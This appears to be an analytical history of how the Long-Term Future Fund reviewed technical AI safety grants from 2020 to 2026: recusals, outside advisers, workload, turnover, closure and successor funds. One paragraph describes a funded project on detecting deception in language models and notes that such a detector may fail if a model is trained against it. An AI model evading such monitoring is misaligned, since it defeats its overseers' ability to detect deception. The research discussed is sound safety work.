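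The fund's policy allowed for this. Habryka circulated a first draft of the fund's conflict-of-interest rules in *Request for Feedback* (2020), and Vollmer posted a later, still provisional version for EA Funds in January 2022. Under the later version, managers should normally withdraw from discussing and voting on applications from close colleagues, close friends, partners or housemates. The other managers could still ask them for information or an opinion, as they would ask any informal adviser. If recusal left nobody able to judge an application, the fund would try to pass it to another good grantmaker. If that failed, the fund preferred an evaluation by someone with a conflict of interest to a significantly worse evaluation or none at all.

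One of the policy's examples is a technical AI safety proposal from a housemate of the only person who knows the research area. If other suitable grantmakers are too busy or have poor judgement, the managers should discuss the conflict carefully, perhaps involve the executive director or the trustees, and then possibly make the grant. Those people could check that the process was fair, but they would not necessarily understand the research better. A researcher from a neighbouring area might understand it better, but the example does not mention asking one.

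Recusals also became harder for outsiders to follow. In December 2021 Hubinger himself evaluated a $17,355 top-up for Shimi and called it "a very robustly good grant". The report contained no recusal notes, and the fund's policy did not require any. The mentoring behind the May recusal may have ended by then, or the managers may have discussed it and decided that it no longer mattered, but readers had no way to find out.

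### How often the managers looked outside

In the May report, managers cited an outsider's opinion of the work itself for six grants. Four were the alignment grants to the anonymous researcher, Wentworth, Reber and Turner. The other two concerned pandemics, where the managers knew less. Gooen was at first highly sceptical of NOVID, an app that warned users when an infection was getting close in their network of contacts. The fund asked several researchers, some in biosecurity, and most were mildly or highly positive. It advanced the project $100,000. Eth, who had no biosecurity background, recommended $37,500 for BugSeq, a company that analyses genetic sequences from environmental samples. He first asked a biorisk specialist about using such sequencing to detect pathogens. The specialist thought the technique was generally valuable, but Eth had to assess the company himself.

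The choice of these six is a judgement call, because praise for a person's work is hard to separate from praise for the person. The six exclude enquiries that only established facts or gathered references. For example, Gleave checked with a student at Cambridge that David Krueger's new laboratory was short of computing power. Habryka surveyed former participants of the AI Safety Camp, a training programme, before giving it $85,000. He had once noted that no alignment researchers seemed to have commented on the research from an earlier camp. The survey showed that most participants had found the camp useful, but it could not show whether their research was any good.

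In their July report, Bergal and colleagues cited no new outside opinion on the technical merits of an alignment proposal. Gleave gave Joe Collman another $35,000 for research on AI safety via debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. He thought Collman's new idea was promising but could not fully assess it because Collman had not yet written it up in detail, and an outside specialist would have had the same trouble. The closest the December report came to outside review was Gleave's remark that experts had praised the work of a doctoral student in AI governance, who received $8,000. That makes seven cases among the 79 grants in the three reports. Ziegler's is the only one in which the fund named an outsider with no evident stake who had looked at the grant itself.

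By the second half of the year, outside researchers were influencing grants more by choosing whom to work with than by reviewing proposals. Cohen's choice of Bernardi is one example. In December, Habryka had little information about Aysajan Eziz but recommended a $45,000 grant because Eziz was going to be Wentworth's apprentice. The fund also gave $305,000 to a fellowship that paired people from other disciplines with alignment mentors, mainly because so many good mentors wanted to take part. Agreeing to supervise someone for months is stronger evidence of confidence in them than praising them to a grantmaker. But mentors choose people who suit their own research agendas, so if the fund had overrated an agenda, relying on mentors' choices would have brought that agenda more money and people without anyone reconsidering it.

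The number of consultations may well be higher than seven. Managers did not have to list everyone they consulted, public reports became optional for recipients in 2021, and Bergal explained that the December write-ups were shorter because the fund had more grants and little time. The fund also showed each write-up to the recipient before publishing it, which gave managers a reason to leave out an adviser's harsher remarks. The reports cover only approved grants, so they omit any proposal the fund rejected on an outside researcher's advice.

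## Technical review as applications grew, 2022 to 2026

In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. Its managers had other jobs and generally still worked on the fund for only 3 to 10 hours a week. In 2023 Bergal thought their hours might be falling.

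She had caused some of the growth by replacing three rounds a year with rolling applications. She believed this gave the fund access to good projects that other funders could not reach, but it also meant that part-time managers could no longer plan around one busy stretch per round. After FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been among the largest donors to effective altruism, collapsed in November 2022, more people applied, and each decision mattered more because less money was available. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *April 2023* that applications averaged 35 a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. The fund raised its bar to a level that would have excluded 28% of its earlier 2022 grants.

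In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linchuan Zhang, 2023), one manager estimated that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff. That left roughly 60 hours a week for 17 applications, or three and a half hours each, including administration and the obvious rejections. Habryka had allowed more time than that in 2019 just for vetting a stranger. Finding a suitable outside researcher, explaining the proposal and weighing the answer had to fit within the same hours.

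### One evaluator and a chair

By 2023 the committee no longer scored most applications together. According to Bergal, the chair, one manager evaluated each of them alone and she then took a second look. A manager described the same arrangement in the September session. But one reply to a question about the number of evaluators said that about two or three typically rated each application. Another said the number was higher for large grants and those close to the threshold. The two accounts are compatible if the chair counts as the second rater. Bergal's is probably the better guide to an ordinary grant, because she assigned the applications and checked the results.

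The change gave outside advisers more influence whenever an evaluator consulted one. When the fund averaged five managers' scores, an adviser who persuaded one manager had only a partial effect on the result. With a single evaluator and a quick check by the chair, persuading the evaluator would usually have been enough. But if the evaluator did not realise that a proposal needed a specialist, the chair, who was the busiest person on the fund, was now the only colleague who might point it out.

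Which manager received an application also mattered more. Zhang said that a research project could excite one manager while others thought it useless for reducing the risk, and that managers differed in how much weight they gave to endorsements and past work. The managers had so little time to discuss grants in 2023 that these disagreements rarely came up. Bergal thought the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

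Managers still voted when they openly disagreed. In their report on the 11 months to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues described a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which runs websites for people new to AI safety. The main investigator strongly supported the grant, and it passed even though two other managers who examined it in detail doubted that it met the bar. Zhang explained that the fund leaned towards approval when one manager was very excited and the others were more neutral, on the theory that following individual enthusiasm is a better way to find the rare big success than seeking consensus. When only one manager evaluates an application, the person excited about it may be the only one who has read it closely.

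### Recruiting and losing researchers

The fund had made alignment researchers managers in 2021, but this worked only while they stayed. By the time Bergal announced in 2023 that she would step down, Gleave, Hubinger and another permanent manager, Becca Kagan, had all left. Bergal wrote that the fund had long struggled to hire, especially in technical alignment, because people wanted to concentrate on their main work. She was herself "not sold" on the idea that people doing good research should also take on grantmaking, though some of her colleagues disagreed. She admitted that her doubts had made her a poor recruiter.

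Her doubt is a reason to use outside advisers instead of managers. A researcher can give an opinion on one proposal in an hour or two, whereas a manager has to commit several hours every week. But someone at the fund must still choose the adviser and understand the reply, so the fund needs some technical knowledge of its own.

Turnover also took up the chair's time. Bergal found that the time she spent on each application was roughly inversely proportional to how long its evaluator had been at the fund. Taken literally, this means she spent six times as long on an application if its evaluator had been there two months rather than a year. New guest managers with research experience therefore increased the chair's workload at first and reduced it only later.

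By mid-2023 the guest managers included Thomas Larsen, Lauro Langosco, Daniel Eth, Matthew Gray and Clara Collier. According to the ARM Fund, Larsen had done alignment research at MIRI before becoming executive director of the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for AI regulation. Langosco was a doctoral student at Cambridge who worked on demonstrating alignment failures and on ways for people to supervise AI systems. Lawrence Chan also became a part-time guest manager and co-wrote the report covering the period to March 2024. He worked on safety standards at ARC Evals, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and had earlier been at CHAI and at Redwood Research, an alignment laboratory. The committee thus regained people who could assess alignment proposals themselves, though Larsen had moved from research into policy.

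### Expertise or time

Zhang thought the most important quality in Bergal's replacement was deep technical knowledge, particularly of alignment, because the fund made more grants there than in any other technical field. He had not studied the history of science funding, but his impression was that new fields usually did well when the people who controlled the money were good at the subject, even if they were not its best scientists. He did not want mediocre scientists, or worse, people without technical training, to set the research agenda by deciding what to fund. He thought his own technical understanding was not deep enough for the job.

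Zhang's list also included a professional network the chair could consult for expert advice on difficult grants. He ranked it much lower and thought a new chair could build one over time. He therefore saw outside advice as something that could supplement a chair's own knowledge but not replace it.

The former manager who was sceptical of funding within existing social circles, apparently Kagan, commented that the fund should hire people with "more time and less expertise". In their experience, managers had very little time or training and a fair amount of power. They had left after FTX collapsed because of their duties on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed EA Funds. They decided not to return because of that scepticism and the lack of supervision.

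The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Zhang was describing a chair and the former manager was mostly describing everyone else. A technically strong chair could check the work of full-time generalists, who would have time to consult specialists and follow up on their answers. The positions conflict over what to do when the fund can't have both. A generalist with ten hours can find two researchers who disagree about a proposal and still be unable to tell which is right, as had happened with Turner's first grant. A specialist with one hour may see the problem immediately, but may also approve a friend's work too easily or share a research group's blind spots. Specialists also get their knowledge of applicants from the social circles that worried the former manager.

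The fund did not find the technical chair Zhang had described. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, became interim chair, and by the next payout report the fund had stopped considering new candidates. Parikh's background was in global priorities research, community building and health policy, though he had evaluated many technical grants at the fund. Zhang joined full-time. On paper, this arrangement was closer to the former manager's proposal, with Chan, Langosco and others supplying the research background part-time.

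### Borrowing Open Philanthropy's judgement

Open Philanthropy was another source of technical opinion. It had provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, and Bergal worked there while chairing the fund. Zhang said he might ask it for a quick explanation when it had already funded, or sometimes when it had rejected, a project in a technical area it knew well, such as biosecurity. Its staff often knew important facts that he did not. He also spent less time checking a project for risks such as reputational damage if Open Philanthropy had already funded it.

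This advice was quick and came from people who had examined the project. However, it covered few applications. Bergal estimated that about 10% of the fund's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes. She added that Ajeya Cotra was Open Philanthropy's only full-time grantmaker for technical AI safety, so the organisation had little spare capacity to advise anyone. It also didn't want to commit to evaluating good applications that the LTFF could not afford.

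If the LTFF had relied on Open Philanthropy's reasons, the two funders would also have been more likely to repeat each other's mistakes, and an applicant whom one had misjudged would have had less chance with the other. From August 2023 the LTFF distanced itself from Open Philanthropy to encourage a wider range of views. Zhang expected to let Open Philanthropy's judgements influence his own less. The aim was sensible, but the LTFF lost a source of advice and did not name a replacement.

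### Outside opinions in the payout reports

The managers now explained far fewer of their decisions. In the report covering January 2022 to April 2023, Bergal and colleagues gave their reasoning for 15 of more than 320 grants. Zhang and colleagues did so for seven of the next 141. Several of these write-ups cite outside opinions, mostly as references for people.

Larsen's write-up of a $167,480 grant shows how he divided the work between himself and his referees. The four applicants wanted to extend a method, developed by Colin Burns and colleagues, for finding out which statements a language model internally represents as true. The method looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity that gives each statement a probability, with the probabilities of a statement and its negation adding up to 1. The applicants proposed looking at two statements at once, which would add further rules,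 such as that "p and q" can't be more probable than p alone.

Larsen doubted that this would lead to a full solution. He expected that such a detector would stop working if developers trained a model against it, so it might reveal deception without helping anyone to remove it. He still valued better detection, because evidence of deception could persuade a developer to stop in time. He worried that nobody on the team had an established research record, but strong references from Burns and John Wentworth made him "a lot more excited". Burns knew the method as well as anyone, though he had an obvious interest in seeing people build on it. Wentworth had been a mentor on the training programme where the team formed, and the LTFF had funded his own research. The references filled a gap in Larsen's knowledge, but he judged the method himself.

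Habryka was less able to judge the work of Vanessa Kosoy, who received $100,000 towards two years of work on a mathematical theory of learning and alignment. He had engaged relatively little with the theory, found it technically dense, and had not found anyone who could explain it to him fairly simply. He relied on "a decent number of positive references" and on Kosoy's contributions to other discussions, which suggested a deep understanding of the problem. He warned that he was deferring to others so heavily that he did not particularly trust his own predictions about the work. A short written review by someone who had mastered the theory would have been most useful for this grant, but such a person would also have been hardest to find outside Kosoy's own circle.

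Habryka cited no advisers when he recommended $220,000 for a year of Turner's research. Four years earlier, other researchers' enthusiasm had been the deciding factor, but Habryka could now judge Turner's work by its results. He still disagreed strongly with Turner's choice of directions, but an approach he had thought fruitless had produced more insight than he expected. Habryka wanted to reward work that showed he had been at least partly wrong, and he considered the fund's grants to Turner among its best in recent years.

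The fullest outside review in either report concerned biosecurity. Zhang asked an academic in the field for frank feedback on a $17,000 grant to an anonymous researcher studying the security of new biotechnology. He then checked the academic's reasoning with a second researcher, who worked outside academia. Both approved of the approach and thought the applicant was suited to it. Zhang was glad of the result but uncomfortable with how much he had to defer to them, including on whether the work was worth its risks. Consulting people both inside and outside academia offers some protection against a shared bias, and Zhang did so for one of the smaller grants in the report.

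One alignment grant drew outside criticism after the fund had paid it. The fund had given Logan Smith $40,000 for six months of work, and he and his colleagues had published results on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Anthropic published similar work at around the same time. Zhang praised both as among the most meaningful advances of 2023. When he circulated a draft, a senior figure in technical AI safety objected that Anthropic's study was much more valuable, because only that study gave other researchers enough evidence to build on. Zhang found this plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and wrote that he lacked the expertise to settle it. He also told a commenter that the critic did not work at Anthropic. He reported no opinion from Chan or Langosco, who were both committee members with technical backgrounds.

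Mentors' choices, which had begun to replace review in 2021, became more important. SERI MATS (later MATS), the programme where Burns's followers had met, pairs junior researchers with established ones for several weeks. The LTFF gave it $316,000 in 2022, when Hubinger and Wentworth were among its mentors. At least 16 of the grants in the report to March 2024 paid for work on the programme or following on from it. When the managers considered paying for Gabriel Mukobi's master's degree at Stanford, they compared him with the weakest MATS graduates they would fund. Some doubted his proposed research, but they did not consider this decisive because the grant was meant to build his skills. MATS had far more qualified applicants than places, so its graduates had already passed a selection that the fund's managers had no time to carry out themselves.

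### Closure in 2026

In early 2025 the fund returned to fixed rounds on a trial basis. *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round* set deadlines of 15 February for applications and the end of March for replies, with a faster route for urgent cases. A team list that EA Funds still displayed in May 2026 had the same nine managers as the report from two years earlier. The advisers listed for the LTFF were Bergal, Vollmer, Ross and Low, none of whom had a job in alignment research.

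The LTFF closed in August 2026. Parikh announced the decision in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), explaining that he and the other managers had more valuable things to do, that other funders now made many similar grants, and that the grants he liked best often created legal trouble for the Centre for Effective Altruism. He also defended the fund's reliance on people who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations. He argued that full-time grantmakers have too little contact with technical work to form deep views of their own, which makes it hard for them to back promising ideas that other people overlook.

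The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, takes the opposite approach. Its leader, Lowe Lundin, announced a full-time team in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026). He had previously run an AI grantmaking programme at the Astralis Foundation and worked on AI in venture capital. He wanted his first grantmaking hire to have initiative and know the field well enough to hold independent views. Parikh is an adviser. Technical AI safety is one of the fund's two main areas, but Lundin did not mention outside review of technical proposals. He did promise quarterly reports explaining representative grants. According to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*, the new fund will most likely be evaluated in early 2027, once there are grants to examine.

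Some of the old managers planned to continue part-time through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, or ARM Fund. Its team in December 2023 was Chan, Habryka, Langosco, Larsen and Parikh, so it offered little of a second opinion on the LTFF. It also planned a more technical advisory board. According to the ARM Fund's *Introducing the AI Risk Mitigation Fund* (2023), the board would meet regularly to review how the managers had made past grants, and individual members might advise on particular ones. A preview version of the ARM Fund's team page names four advisers, including Sam Bowman, who directs an alignment research division at Anthropic, and Gleave, by then head of the alignment non-profit FAR AI. Another preview version lists none, so it is uncertain whether the board ever worked as planned.

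About $2.8 million of the LTFF's remaining money was to go to existing applicants and other projects, mostly through Habryka's new platform, Lightcone Commons. Evaluators there rank projects, and each funder decides which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give them. A donor could therefore give extra weight to an alignment researcher, who would influence the allocation directly without first having to convince a manager. Evaluators normally receive 2% of the money directed through them, according to *Lightcone Commons*, which gives busy researchers some reason to take part. Lightcone waived its fees on the LTFF's contribution. A commenter was more concerned that, in such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

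The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which uses the same ranking system, publishes the names of most of its evaluators. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names the nine of twelve who agreed to be identified. They include Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon of MIRI, along with writers and policy specialists, so donors can at least judge the mix of expertise.

The Alignment Project, a much larger programme led by Britain's AI Security Institute, handled about as many applications as the LTFF by reviewing them in stages. It received more than 800 in the first round, invited full applications for 101 of them, or about one in eight, and announced 60 grants. In the 11 months to March 2024, the LTFF received 825 applications and rejected 153 at a first look, which left its mostly part-time managers 672 to evaluate.
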